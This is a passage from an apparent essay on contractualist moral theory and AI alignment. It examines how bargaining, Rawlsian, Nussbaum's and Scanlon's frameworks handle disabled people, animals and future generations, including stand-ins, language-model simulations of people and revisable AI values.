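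A defender of the bargain could reply that Grace's brother has bargaining power and will refuse any agreement that neglects her. But Grace would then be protected only because her brother wants her to be, as he might also want his garden to be, and a resident without relatives would have no protection.

The other common reply is that anyone could have a stroke tomorrow, so even selfish bargainers would want good care for disabled people. This works for disabilities that people acquire, but not for Grace's, because the adults who are bargaining already know they weren't born with it. They could agree to insure each other and still leave her out. The argument doesn't protect hens either, because no bargainer could become one.

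The bargaining view also, oddly, gives people more reason to include a company's trading software in the agreement than to include Grace. The software can offer and withhold things they want, so they have a selfish reason to reach terms with it, whether or not it can feel anything. They have no such reason to reach terms with Grace, although she can certainly feel hunger.

### Nussbaum's critique

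The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Rawls's theory has the same problem. Her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that contract theories exclude disabled people, foreigners and animals because they don't separate the question of who chooses the principles from the question of whom the principles are for. The choosers in these theories are adults with roughly equal abilities who can all contribute, so the resulting principles are for adults of that kind.

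Rawls assumed that the parties stand for citizens who cooperate fully throughout their lives, and he left severe disability for legislators to deal with later. Nussbaum objects that by then the parties have already decided how to measure who is worst off. Rawls measured this mainly by income and wealth, so if the care home spends an average income on Grace, she doesn't count as badly off, even if she never leaves her room.

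To cover foreigners, Rawls imagined another agreement, between representatives of whole peoples. Nussbaum objects that this agreement takes the existing states, rich and poor, as its starting point. An agreement on AI between a few governments could repeat the problem if farmers in a country outside the talks end up relying on the systems it covers. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but placed it outside his theory of justice.

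Nussbaum starts instead from what a creature needs to live with dignity. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and relationships, and holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, whatever they contribute. On this view, the care home's system must leave Grace enough time to eat, and nobody has to work out what she could have bargained for.

However, Gabriel argued for agreement because reasonable people disagree about how to live, and by writing a list of entitlements, Nussbaum may seem to be imposing her answer on them. She hopes that people of different faiths could accept the list for their own reasons, as in an overlapping consensus. That hope is reasonable in Grace's case, since almost every tradition condemns starving a disabled woman. It is much weaker for hens, because people disagree deeply about whether animals have rights, whether they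 matter less than people, and whether the law should enforce either view.

### Power, voice and standing

Critics of contract theories often conflate three ways of being left out. A person may lack *power*, meaning she has nothing to withhold; a *voice*, meaning she can't take part in the procedure; or *standing*, meaning nobody has to justify the principles to her. These can occur separately, as a few cases show.

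| | Power | Voice | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse who can strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A refugee with a phone | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| A rich man in a coma | Yes, through his lawyers | No | Yes |
| Grace | No | Not in words | Yes, on most views |
| A hen | No | No | Disputed |
| A company's trading software | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Each form of contractualism handles the three differently.

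| Form of agreement | Does it leave out those without power? | Does it leave out those without a voice? | Who has standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's bargain | Yes | No | Those with whom cooperation pays |
| Rawls's veil | No | No | Those whose positions the theorist puts behind it |
| Scanlon's test | No | No | Those who can weigh reasons, and perhaps others |
| Habermas's discourse | No | Yes, unless somebody speaks for them | Those who could join the argument |
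| Surveys and assemblies | Not by rule | Yes | Those whom the organisers list |

The entry on voice in Gauthier's row reflects a point Eggers makes in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*: modern contractarians such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind. Eggers therefore calls it a misunderstanding to think that small children and comatose patients fall outside the contract because they can't agree to anything. The rich man in the coma is included because others still gain by dealing with his estate. Grace would be excluded even if she were taught to speak, because she would still have no power.

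Habermas rules out threats, so Grace's lack of power doesn't put her at a disadvantage. But he also wants the people whom a norm affects to argue about it and express their own needs, which Grace can't do. Her brother could argue for her, but he would have to guess at her needs, and the discourse principle was attractive partly because it didn't rely on one person's guesses about another.

### Putting animals behind the veil

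Rawls's parties don't care about power, so the only issue is which positions they might turn out to occupy. *Contractualism and Animals* notes that the veil of ignorance already hides how intelligent they are. The veil could hide their species too. A critic will object that a party can tell she is human because she is reasoning. One answer draws on Nussbaum's distinction between those who choose the principles and those the principles are for, who need not be the same.

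But adding hens changes the results drastically. Suppose a policy for farm software would raise the welfare of hens from 2 to 5 and lower that of the poorest people from 10 to 6. Maximin favours the policy, because the lowest score rises from 2 to 5. It would go on favouring hens over people until the hens were no longer worst off. Harsanyi's chooser would also give more weight to chickens than to people, because there are several times as many chickens. Some people will accept these results, and others will take them as proof that hens should not be included. The example also requires measuring a hen's welfare and a person's on one scale, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

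### Scanlon's trustees

Scanlon's test requires someone who could object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grounds morality in a relationship people have simply as "fellow rational beings", and his theory seems to leave out animals, among others. He includes infants because infancy is a stage in the life of someone who will later weigh reasons. He also includes people like Grace because they are born to human parents, which he thinks gives us good reason to treat them as we treat other people.

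For other creatures, Scanlon considers a *trustee*, an imagined representative who could reject principles on behalf of a being that can't assess reasons. He leaves open that hurting animals may instead be wrong in a broader sense than the one his theory explains.

Suppose an AI system controls the fans in a barn of hens. Running them less on hot days would save each egg buyer 1 unit a year and harm each hen by 20 units. If a trustee may object for a single hen, her loss of 20 is weighed against one buyer's gain of 1, so the fans stay on however many people buy eggs.

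Without a trustee for the hens, hardly any objection is left. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only because of what it does to some individual, not because it makes the world worse. A neighbour who hates the thought of suffering hens can object to her own distress, but her objection might count for only half a unit. The buyers would then win by 1 to 0.5, although the hens suffer just as much with or without a trustee. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, wanted to drop Scanlon's restriction. People could then object to the hens' suffering directly, but they could also object that saving one person instead of five makes the world worse, so the theory would lose much of what distinguishes it from adding up gains and losses.

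The trustee seems the better solution, because each objection still belongs to the creature that suffers. But the theorist has to decide which creatures get trustees, on grounds that don't come from the test itself. The ability to suffer is the obvious ground. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still finds the idea of justifiability to others appealing, but says that his two contributions to it, including his specific moral theory, "may well have been mistakes".

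### Why people care about those who can't bargain

Most people think they owe something to infants and animals, which is hard to explain on the theory that ordinary moral judgement approximates a bargain. In his 2026 commentary *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many judgements their theory can't easily explain, including those about animals and future generations, and overstate how many rival theories fail to explain. A utilitarian, for instance, can explain concern for hens simply by saying that people think suffering is bad.

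Levine and colleagues concede some of this in their original article. They point out that nobody has less bargaining power than an infant, and think evolution explains parents' devotion better than rational agreement does. They also ask who takes part in a bargain. For example, they ask whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them from school, but leave the question for later research.

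For other cases, they suggest several ways to extend the theory. People may apply a habit too widely, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist he will never see again as politely as a regular customer. People may also be kind to the powerless to impress others who have something to offer. Or they may be imagining an agreement behind a veil of ignorance.

These suggestions could well explain why people behave decently, but two of them would be poor foundations for an AI system. Habits carry over best to people who resemble one's usual partners, and a hen does not. A wish to impress works only when somebody is watching, and nobody may be watching when software adjusts the fans in a closed barn at night. The veil is more promising, if somebody puts Grace and the hen behind it. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and her co-authors reply to Lloyd and the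 other commentators together, sorting their answers into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications.

Including someone in an AI system's bargain may not be enough to protect them. If the care home's system used the formula in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* and counted Grace, her disagreement point would be too low to protect her, as Carla's was. Without the home she would have no care at all, so twenty minutes for a meal would count as an enormous benefit. Her lack of power would still reduce her share, even though the formula includes her.

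### Guardians, advocates and assemblies

In a real procedure, Grace needs a *stand-in*, meaning a person, office or model that represents parties who can't speak for themselves. Her brother is the obvious choice, since he has known her all her life and can tell when she is in pain. But he may also pay some of her fees, which would give him a reason to accept cheaper care. Courts that appoint guardians can replace them over this sort of conflict if somebody reports it.

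Some places have appointed people to represent animals and rivers. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cruelty cases. In March 2010, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers nationwide. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two human representatives, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Because the two can disagree, it is harder for either side to present its own wishes as the river's interests.

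A stand-in who can only give speeches, like a citizens' assembly with no authority, can't make anyone act. *Response to Alasdair Cochrane* therefore argues that the powerless need legal standing, so that they can challenge officials who don't carry out a right the constitution guarantees. It also argues that a majority shouldn't be able to overturn certain rights of animals and underprivileged people. In the care home, Grace's guardian could then challenge her mealtimes before someone able to order a change, even if every other resident had voted for the system.

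Santiago-Ávila, Treves and Lynn (2020), in *Just preservation, trusteeship and multispecies justice*, defend a broad form of trusteeship, in which trustees would intervene in law on behalf of animals, young people and future generations. Palmer and Fischer (2019), in *Just policy paralysis?*, had objected to the original proposal on the grounds that these groups have deep conflicts of interest, both between groups and within them. For example, a trustee for songbirds would want fewer cats, which a trustee for cats would oppose. Policymakers who try to account for all these interests may be unable to decide anything.

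Giving every trustee a veto seriously risks paralysis, because almost any plan will harm some creature. The risk is smaller if trustees can only state objections, which somebody then compares. In the barn, this comparison is easy. Appointing trustees only for those whose lives the system directly controls also helps. The barn's software would then need trustees for its hens, but not for every bird in the district.

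Assemblies can include stand-ins too. In the Council of All Beings, a workshop that the activists John Seed and Joanna Macy developed in the 1980s, each participant speaks in the first person as an animal, a plant or a place. This may draw attention to effects people had overlooked. But a participant who speaks as a river still chooses the words, and saying "I" makes that easier to forget. An expert on hens who says what she knows and how sure she is would be easier to question than someone speaking as a hen.

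### Guessing what others would accept

Human stand-ins also tend to see things from their own position. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) reviews negotiation research showing that people overestimate how strong their arguments are, how fair their position is and how much others will agree with them. They still misunderstand the other side after negotiating with it. People also tend to think of themselves as objective, so they expect any reasonable person to share their view.

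In an ordinary negotiation, the other party can correct some of these errors. Mullen and Bauman note that the other party is likely to reject a proposal based on a self-centred guess, which can make the proposer reconsider. Grace can't reject a proposal in words. If her brother hates being fussed over at meals and assumes that she does too, he may accept the shorter mealtimes in good faith, and his mistake may go uncorrected.

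Mullen and Bauman cite evidence that when people think a process was fair, they often accept results they would otherwise reject. A stand-in can't also provide this benefit in the same way. The process may reassure Grace's brother, but it does nothing for Grace, who needs her mealtimes to be right.

### Language models as stand-ins

An organiser could also ask a language model to speak for Grace, as in virtual bargaining. If the model lacks information about someone, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests using "reasonable priors", meaning sensible assumptions. Another suggestion is to have several AI systems debate, each representing a different party, and let a committee of people accept or reject the result.

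Simulations of this kind can be quite accurate when the person has already said a great deal. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. When the model answered a standard social survey as each person, its answers matched theirs about 85% as well as their own answers matched when they retook the survey two weeks later. But both the simulation and the test of it depended on people who could talk, and Grace can't give an interview or answer a survey.

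Models have done worse when given only a label, such as a person's race or disability. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson studied four models, with 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities. The models could answer more as outsiders imagine a group's members than as the members themselves do. Their answers were also less varied than those of real members.

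Newer models may do better, but Wang and her co-authors trace both faults to how developers train models. Most text doesn't state who wrote it, so a model has trouble separating what blind people write from what others write about them. Training also rewards likely answers over unusual ones.

When a model simulates people's votes, it can flatten their differences and so undo the protections that a good aggregation rule provides. Suppose 70 of a care home's 100 residents would rather bathe in the morning and 30 in the evening. If a model simulates all 100 and gives the most likely answer each time, it will produce 100 votes for the morning. A rule that guarantees minorities their share would then not help the 30 residents, because none of the simulated votes reflect their preference.

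Caricature is probably a greater risk for people like Grace. She has written nothing, so everything a model has learned about people in her condition comes from doctors, carers, relatives and strangers. Groups that have left only a little text face a smaller version of this risk, because a model trained on little text in their language must rely on what it learned about other people. Its answer may be as fluent as one based on thousands of documents, so the committee would have no warning that it was mostly guesswork.

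An organiser could simulate Grace with several models and keep the one that produced no objection to short meals, which is a version of what Deck and colleagues call "translation hacking". Even an honest organiser might choose a model that had learned from ordinary moral judgements, and Le Pargneux and Cushman found that people making such judgements hold weaker parties to stricter standards.

### Who checks the stand-in

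If people who use the Habermas Machine saw its predictions about them, they could correct the mistakes, but Grace couldn't correct a prediction she doesn't understand. Other checks are possible, though none is as good as a person's own corrections.

The most direct check is to watch what happens. Grace can't discuss mealtimes, but she can push a plate away, cry or lose weight. Researchers study hens' preferences similarly, for example by measuring how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest. If the brother or the model says that Grace is content with twenty minutes and she loses five kilograms, the stand-in is wrong. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to anyone's interests, as Gabriel pointed out, but it is a useful check because it doesn't come from the stand-in. This check can't be used for people not yet born.

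Organisers can also test a stand-in on people who are able to answer. Before using a model to speak for Grace, they could have it predict the wishes of disabled residents who communicate with pictures or a speech device, then check its predictions with those residents. A model that failed would be unfit to speak for Grace, but one that passed might still be wrong about her because she, unlike those residents, cannot answer.

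Since these checks are weak, it makes sense to ask less of stand-ins. A guardian or a model can be confident that Grace needs food, relief from pain and some company, but would largely be guessing whether she would give up an hour of company for a better wheelchair. Rights to the basics, as in Nussbaum's list, would protect her without anyone having to simulate a negotiation. Stand-ins could then concentrate on reporting when the system violates those rights.

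Somebody also has to be able to dismiss a stand-in who does the job badly. A court or an independent inspector could do this, after hearing complaints from staff, relatives and other residents and comparing what the stand-in said with Grace's medical records. It should not be the care home or the company that sells the software, because both save money if Grace's representative is easily satisfied. If her only representative were a model supplied by the software company, the company would be on both sides of the negotiation.

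## Future generations

Care home staff can see that Grace is losing weight, but nobody can observe how a policy affects people who do not exist yet. Suppose the residents of a dry valley are deciding how fast to pump water from an aquifer that refills very slowly. If they pump fast, they will live a little better than they do now, but Nia, who will be born there in 200 years, will have barely enough to drink. She can't vote on the pumping, answer a survey or show what she wants by pushing a plate away. A stand-in could speak for her, but would know far less about her than Grace's brother knows about Grace.

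Nia also has no power over the residents. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack, 2019) distinguishes "soft" problems between generations whose lives overlap from the "hard" problem between generations whose lives never do. Young people can refuse to fund their parents' pensions, so parents have some reason to treat them well. The most Nia could do is damage the residents' reputations after they are dead.

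### How a choice decides who will live

The pumps also affect who will be born. *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns, 2015) explains that a child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and would be a different person. Heavy pumping would create farm jobs, bring newcomers to the valley, and change which couples meet and when they have children. After enough generations, the valley would contain none of the people who would have lived there if the residents had pumped less.

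Nia, then, exists only because the residents pumped hard. If her life is difficult but worth living, they don't seem to have made her worse off, because otherwise she would never have lived. This is the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes Derek Parfit's analysis of it as central to the debate. Most people still think the residents would be doing something wrong, and each form of contractualism has to explain why.

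### A chain of overlapping generations

Gauthier's bargainers cooperate only with people who can benefit them, and Nia can't. He still thinks self-interest protects her indirectly, because generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with both older and younger people, and these dealings link the present to the distant future.

*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999) illustrates the idea with a family. You will need your daughter's care when you are old. She will need care from a nephew who has not been born yet, and he will help her only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless you set that money aside for him, your daughter will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If care would otherwise cost you more than £10,000, you are better off providing for the nephew, even if you will never meet him.

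The philosopher Joseph Heath turned this idea into a game, which Arrhenius simplifies. Each person lives for four periods of twenty years, so four people of different ages are alive at any time, and they can grow corn together. If *x* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*x* and everyone else gets 2*x* + 3, so each gets 3 if nobody cooperates. The oldest person never cooperates, because nobody can punish her later. The other three cooperate as long as nobody younger than the oldest has ever failed to. The oldest then gets 9 and the others get 6 each. Someone who cheated in her first period would get 16 over her lifetime instead of 27.

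Suppose the people in period 1 can use a fertiliser that increases their harvest but ruins the soil for ever from period 5. Nobody in period 4 would have a reason to cooperate, since there would be no later cooperation to lose. People in period 3 could foresee this and would stop cooperating too, and by the same reasoning so would people in periods 2 and 1. Heath concludes that ruining the soil would be irrational. Arrhenius doubts that people reason backwards so reliably, but his main objection is that the argument covers only permanent ruin. The table shows what happens if the soil fails in period 5 and then recovers.

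| Period | Without fertiliser (oldest to youngest) | With fertiliser | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 12, 9, 9, 9 | +12 |
| 2 and 3 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 4, 4 | −5 |
| 5 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | −15 |
| 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

Later people lose 20 so that earlier people can gain 12, yet nobody has a reason to break the chain. The two youngest people in period 4 will live to see the soil recover, so they do better by cooperating until then. People in period 6 could use the fertiliser again. If more generations are alive at once, the chain can continue even when the damage lasts longer.

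Permanent damage can also leave the chain intact if cooperating remains slightly better than acting alone. Suppose the first generation reduces what later people get by cooperating to 1 and what they get alone to 0. Later people will still cooperate because they need to in order to survive. As with Carla and the Nash solution, their terrible disagreement point gives them a reason to accept terrible terms.

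Heath chooses among the stable arrangements by imagining a bargain in which earlier and later generations share the gains roughly equally. Arrhenius replies that the imagined bargain alone would then determine the result, and that the view would lose its main attraction, because the first generation has no selfish reason to accept equal shares. Gardiner (2009), in *A Contract on Future Generations?*, argues that generations face a more severe problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner would rather both cooperate than neither, but the first generation would prefer that nobody saves, because it pays for later generations and receives nothing from earlier ones.

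### What Rawls's parties would save

Rawls's parties don't know which generation they belong to, but they do know that they all belong to the same one. Nothing they agree to can change whether earlier generations saved, so if they care only about themselves, they should agree to save nothing for later generations.

Maximin doesn't help either. Suppose that without saving every generation would get 10, while with saving the first would get 8, the second 15 and the third 20. Under maximin, no generation should save, because the worst-off generation would get 10 without saving and only 8 with it. Rawls therefore did not use maximin to set the rate of saving. He thought each generation should save to help build just institutions, not to make later people as rich as possible, and that once these institutions were secure, justice would no longer require anyone to save more.

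Rawls assumed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that each party cares about someone in the next generation, so that the parties would have a reason to save. A grandfather who cares about his son will also take account of his granddaughter, because his son cares about her, and so on down the family line.

Critics objected to this assumption. Jane English pointed out that Rawls himself had argued against making the parties benevolent, since it would complicate the theory and require stronger assumptions about people. Brian Barry called the change ad hoc, because its only purpose was to produce the answer Rawls wanted. Finneron-Burns adds that if Rawls may give the parties a concern for their descendants to justify saving, someone else could give them a concern for their contemporaries to justify full equality. She also cites Barry's example of "sleepers", policies whose harm appears only after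 several generations. Parties who care mainly about their children and grandchildren could allow the residents to empty the aquifer slowly enough that only Nia goes thirsty.

Even if the chain of affection reached Nia, it would protect her because of other people's feelings, which is an odd reason. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, compare a bomb that kills children in a park today with a time bomb that kills children there several generations later. Most people think both acts are wrong for the same reasons. But on Rawls's account, the later children count because somebody cares about somebody who cares about them, rather than because they are free and equal persons, which is why today's children count.

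They find the same fault in the theory of Bruce Ackerman, who holds that citizens must be able to answer any complaint the next generation will make. Suppose we each started with one grain of a resource and leave 100,000 grains to our children, who number 75,000. If our children consume one grain each and can produce only 25,000 more, they will leave 50,000 grains to the next 75,000 people. Our children could then complain that we made it impossible for them both to live as well as we did and to treat their own successors fairly. Ackerman's theory therefore protects people in the distant future, but only because neglecting them would leave us unable to answer our children's complaint.

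Rawls later dropped the assumption about affection and adopted English's suggestion that the parties must choose the principle of saving they would want every earlier generation to have followed. They won't choose to save nothing, because they would then inherit nothing, or to save everything, because they would have nothing to live on. This approach is much better, since the parties must consider both what they receive and what they give up. Gardiner objects that it does not fit the first generation, which has no predecessors, or cases in which earlier choices determine how many generations there will be.

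*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) asks what it means to want earlier generations to have followed a principle. If Nia is glad to be alive, she may want the residents to have pumped heavily, since otherwise she would not exist. But it would be absurd to conclude that this makes heavy pumping just.

### A veil over every generation

Perhaps the parties should come from all generations. The residents would then choose how fast to pump without knowing whether they live now or in Nia's time. Rawls thought imagining such a meeting would "stretch fantasy too far". Finneron-Burns finds this objection strange, since Rawls already asks us to imagine people who don't know their own age, sex or idea of a good life.

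The main difficulty is deciding which future people take part in the agreement. If only people who will actually live may take part, someone has to identify them before the parties choose a policy, but that policy determines who will live. Nia, for example, might vote for light pumping and thereby prevent her own birth. Parfit thought that letting the parties assume they will exist whatever they choose is like letting them assume they will be men when they choose a principle that disadvantages women.

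Inviting everyone who *could* exist avoids that bias but creates other problems. Most of those present would never live under the principles they chose. They would also have to judge whether living is better for them than never existing, and many philosophers doubt that this comparison makes sense.

Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a case in which a meeting of actual people goes badly. A first generation can either consume everything and have no children, or save and have descendants who will live much better than it does. The parties know that they exist and that a second generation will exist only if they choose to save. They can therefore work out that they must be the first generation, even though the veil is meant to hide this, so they consume everything and have no children.

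In their solution, the parties learn from their choice which principle their society follows, but the choice doesn't cause anything. They use *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the option you would be happiest to learn you will choose. Since every generation is assumed to comply with the chosen principle, parties who choose to save learn that their predecessors saved too, which is good news for them. The parties also can't infer that they are the first generation, because their choice doesn't create anybody.

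This removes several problems at once, but the parties still need a way to deal with people who may or may not exist. Suppose the first generation would get 5 if it saved nothing and had no children. If it saved, it would get 1, and there would be a 50% chance of a second generation of the same size that would get 13. There are three ways to calculate the value of saving:

- Average what each generation would get if it existed: (1 + 13) / 2 = 7.
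- Treat the three positions a party might occupy as equally likely: (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 = 5.
- Find the average in each outcome, then average the outcomes: (7 + 1) / 2 = 4.

Saving is therefore better than, as good as or worse than not saving, depending on the method. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the methods that give 7 and 5 because, over a series of choices, each can lead to a plan that leaves everyone worse off no matter how chance events turn out. Under the remaining method, the parties maximise expected average well-being, so here they would save nothing.

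That is close to Harsanyi's view and has the same difficulties. It implies that a single generation with a well-being of 10 would be better than the same generation followed by a thousand more at 9. Whether it was good to have a child could also depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since their lives affect the average. Gustafsson and Mogensen say that selfish parties would ignore such objections, but accept that the objections may count against the whole approach. They seem to me strong enough to be a serious drawback of repairing the veil this way.

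### What Nia could object to

Scanlon's test doesn't require imagining a meeting, so it avoids the problem of deciding who would attend. Finneron-Burns argues that the residents owe a justification to everyone who will exist, including people who can never do anything for them, but not to people who will never exist. Preventing someone's existence therefore gives that person no complaint, though people alive now may have strong reasons to object to human extinction.

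Nia's objection to heavy pumping still poses a problem for the test, because she would not have existed without the pumping. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, nevertheless argues that policies can wrong future people by putting their interests at risk. His wider view, which Finneron-Burns supports, is that the test concerns *types* of people. We can work out what employers owe employees without knowing their names. In the same way, we can ask what anyone living in the valley after heavy pumping could object to, and Nia can make that objection because she turns out to be such a person. Katz reports the claim that contractualism "gets around" the non-identity problem in this way.

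Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, thinks the argument fails to distinguish two ideas, both of which conflict with Scanlon's theory. The first is that the type itself has a reason to object, but "future resident" is a description, and only people have reasons. The second is that Nia can object because heavy pumping is bad for people of her type, but Scanlon allows people to object only on their own behalf, and Nia herself has lost nothing by being born.

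The comparison with employees hides this difficulty. An employee whose boss ignores safety rules could have had the same job in a safer factory, but Nia could not have had the same life in a wetter valley. Martin accepts that standpoints are useful when we don't know much about the people, because we can use them to infer what reasons people in a certain position probably have. If we then learn that a particular person doesn't have those reasons, the standpoint shouldn't override the facts about her.

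Cormack instead distinguishes wronging someone from harming them. Future people will have rights, whoever they turn out to be, and the residents can violate those rights without making anyone worse off than she would otherwise have been. If Nia has a right to enough water, the residents wrong her by leaving her without it, even though she is glad to be alive. This seems the most promising answer, because it doesn't require comparing Nia's life with no life at all. It works best for serious deprivation. If Nia had plenty of water but a slightly less comfortable life than other possible residents would have had, it is hard to see which of her rights the residents had violated.

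Anyone who still thinks the residents should have left the valley in a better state can say that the outcome is worse without claiming that it wrongs Nia. Scanlon excludes such objections, as he did in the example of the hens, where nobody could object on their behalf. Finneron-Burns works within Scanlon's limits and argues for a principle based largely on whether future people's lives are good enough.

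### Whose beliefs does the agreement rest on?

Even if the philosophers found a fair way to represent Nia, somebody would still have to decide what the parties should want for her. In his later work, Rawls based his list of primary goods on ideas already present in the culture of democratic societies.

Arrhenius and Andersson ask who "we" are when a theory appeals to beliefs that we share, a question they call the *new assignment problem*. A veil of ignorance might represent all generations equally, but if the list of primary goods comes from present-day beliefs, people living now still set the terms for everyone else. A list based on the public culture of two hundred years ago would probably look quite different from ours, and we have little reason to expect the changes to stop.

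A defender of Rawls could reply that some ideals last, and that people in Nia's time may still believe that everyone is free and equal. Arrhenius and Andersson answer that these people may interpret the ideal differently and so want different things from it. Rawls thinks free people can revise or abandon any of their aims. Others think a person's deepest commitments are part of who she is, and they might want institutions that give more protection to communities and less to individual choice.

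A society may also abandon the ideal. Arrhenius and Andersson imagine Ada, born while her country is a liberal democracy, and Bea, born after it has become authoritarian. If a theory applies only to liberal democracies, we could owe Ada a share of natural resources and owe Bea nothing, although neither chose when to be born. Arrhenius and Andersson rightly find this implausible.

Gauthier's theory avoids the problem because it starts from claims about rationality that are supposed to hold in every society, and Arrhenius and Andersson think Scanlon's can be read in a similar way. Rawls could do the same by relying on needs that all humans share, but Arrhenius and Andersson point out that his theory would then no longer rest on the beliefs of a particular culture, as his later version was meant to. The move is still useful in practice. The residents can know that Nia will need water without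 knowing what she will believe. They have much less basis for deciding how she should weigh privacy against community, or work against leisure.

### Voting for people who come later

Philosophers disagree about why people should save for the future, but an experiment can show which rules make them do it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the *intergenerational goods game*. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation. Otherwise, all later generations get nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

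When participants decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10, but the pools still ran out. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, four had a full pool in that generation, two in the third, and none in the fourth. If three people take 10 and the other two take 20, the total is 70 instead of 50, so a few greedy people can ruin the pool for everyone who comes later.

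Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and everyone received the median amount. If three people vote for 10 and two vote for 20, the median is 10 and the pool refills. With voting, all 20 pools lasted until the games ended. The share of people who proposed 10 or less also rose to 88%, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of their restraint.

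Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In another version of the experiment, three members voted and accepted the result, while the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, only 1.5% of pools survived for 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five members. A valley that limits pumping on some farms and exempts the rest would probably see a similar result.

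Later groups had no vote, so they depended entirely on the goodwill of the people who did. If three of the five had wanted 20 units each, a binding vote would have emptied the pool at once. Participants also knew exactly how much they could safely take. The residents of the valley may not know how fast the aquifer refills, and those who want to pump more will have a reason to believe the most optimistic estimate. Voting remained fairly effective when Hauser and colleagues changed the game so that participants had to give up more to preserve the pool, but giving up units in a game is much easier than giving up part of a farm's income.

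### Imaginary citizens and real commissioners

In the Japanese research programme *Future Design*, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues try to give later generations a voice in the discussion by asking some participants to speak as people living decades from now. In 2015 the town of Yahaba used this method for its long-term planning, with some residents speaking for themselves and others as residents of 2060.

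In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the groups after them. When one member had to represent later generations, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. But a person who must speak for the future can easily guess what the organisers hope she will say, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept large sacrifices in real budgets.

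The imaginary citizens also bring present-day beliefs with them, which is a practical example of the new assignment problem. Someone playing a resident of 2060 can remind the others that pipes wear out and wells run dry. But if she says that people in 2060 will care less about owning a house, she is guessing, and nobody from 2060 can correct her. Organisers could ask several people to play the part separately and treat their disagreements as a sign of how uncertain such guesses are.

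A public office can keep raising a problem for years after a workshop would have ended. Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015 and appointed a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A body that rejects one of the commissioner's recommendations has to publish its reasons. The office represents future people but has little power, because the commissioner can't overturn the body's decision.

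People alive today also control whether such an office survives. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner in 2008, then replaced the office a few years later with a deputy to the general ombudsman. Grace's guardian could go to court if the care home dismissed him for complaining, but people not yet born can't protest when someone closes the office that represents them.

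### Values that outlast the people who chose them

The choice of an AI system's values could affect later generations even if the system never manages a resource they will need, such as an aquifer. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) goes further than Gabriel's warning about present-day morality. It describes *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system could keep the same values for much longer, because software doesn't age and people can copy it exactly.

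Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it. A child who grows up with an AI tutor may learn to see its values as common sense. Her approval of them as an adult would then be weaker evidence that they are good than if she had formed her views independently. Surveying each new generation would not reveal the problem, because people might sincerely endorse the values that had shaped them, as with the adapted preferences that worried Sen.

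The obvious way to protect future generations is a *revision clause*, a rule that requires or allows people to reconsider a document later. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living. The choices of Frazier's proposed council would expire after two years. *Living constitutions* sets no expiry date, but people could later revive the minority texts it preserves. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution for Claude, but a company can put off a revision that it only expects to make.

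Rawls's later test gives a good reason to insist that the values of AI systems stay open to revision. Suppose people in 1800 had built machines that enforced their views about slavery and the position of women, and had made those views impossible to change. However confident they were, we would not want them to have done that. By the same test, we should not do it to people in 2200. This argument does not require us to predict which of our beliefs they will reject.

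Easy revision has a drawback, though, because only people alive at the time can take part. If a model constitution required AI systems to protect the interests of future generations, a majority that found this too burdensome could remove the requirement at the next review. It would make sense to require more than a simple majority to weaken such a protection, while leaving most other provisions easy to change. That would entrench one present-day value, but mainly the value of letting later people live decently and choose for themselves.

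Revision also can't undo everything a system has already done. Nia's generation could change the rule on pumping but could not quickly refill the aquifer. A system that follows today's values should therefore need much stronger justification for actions that later people could not reverse.
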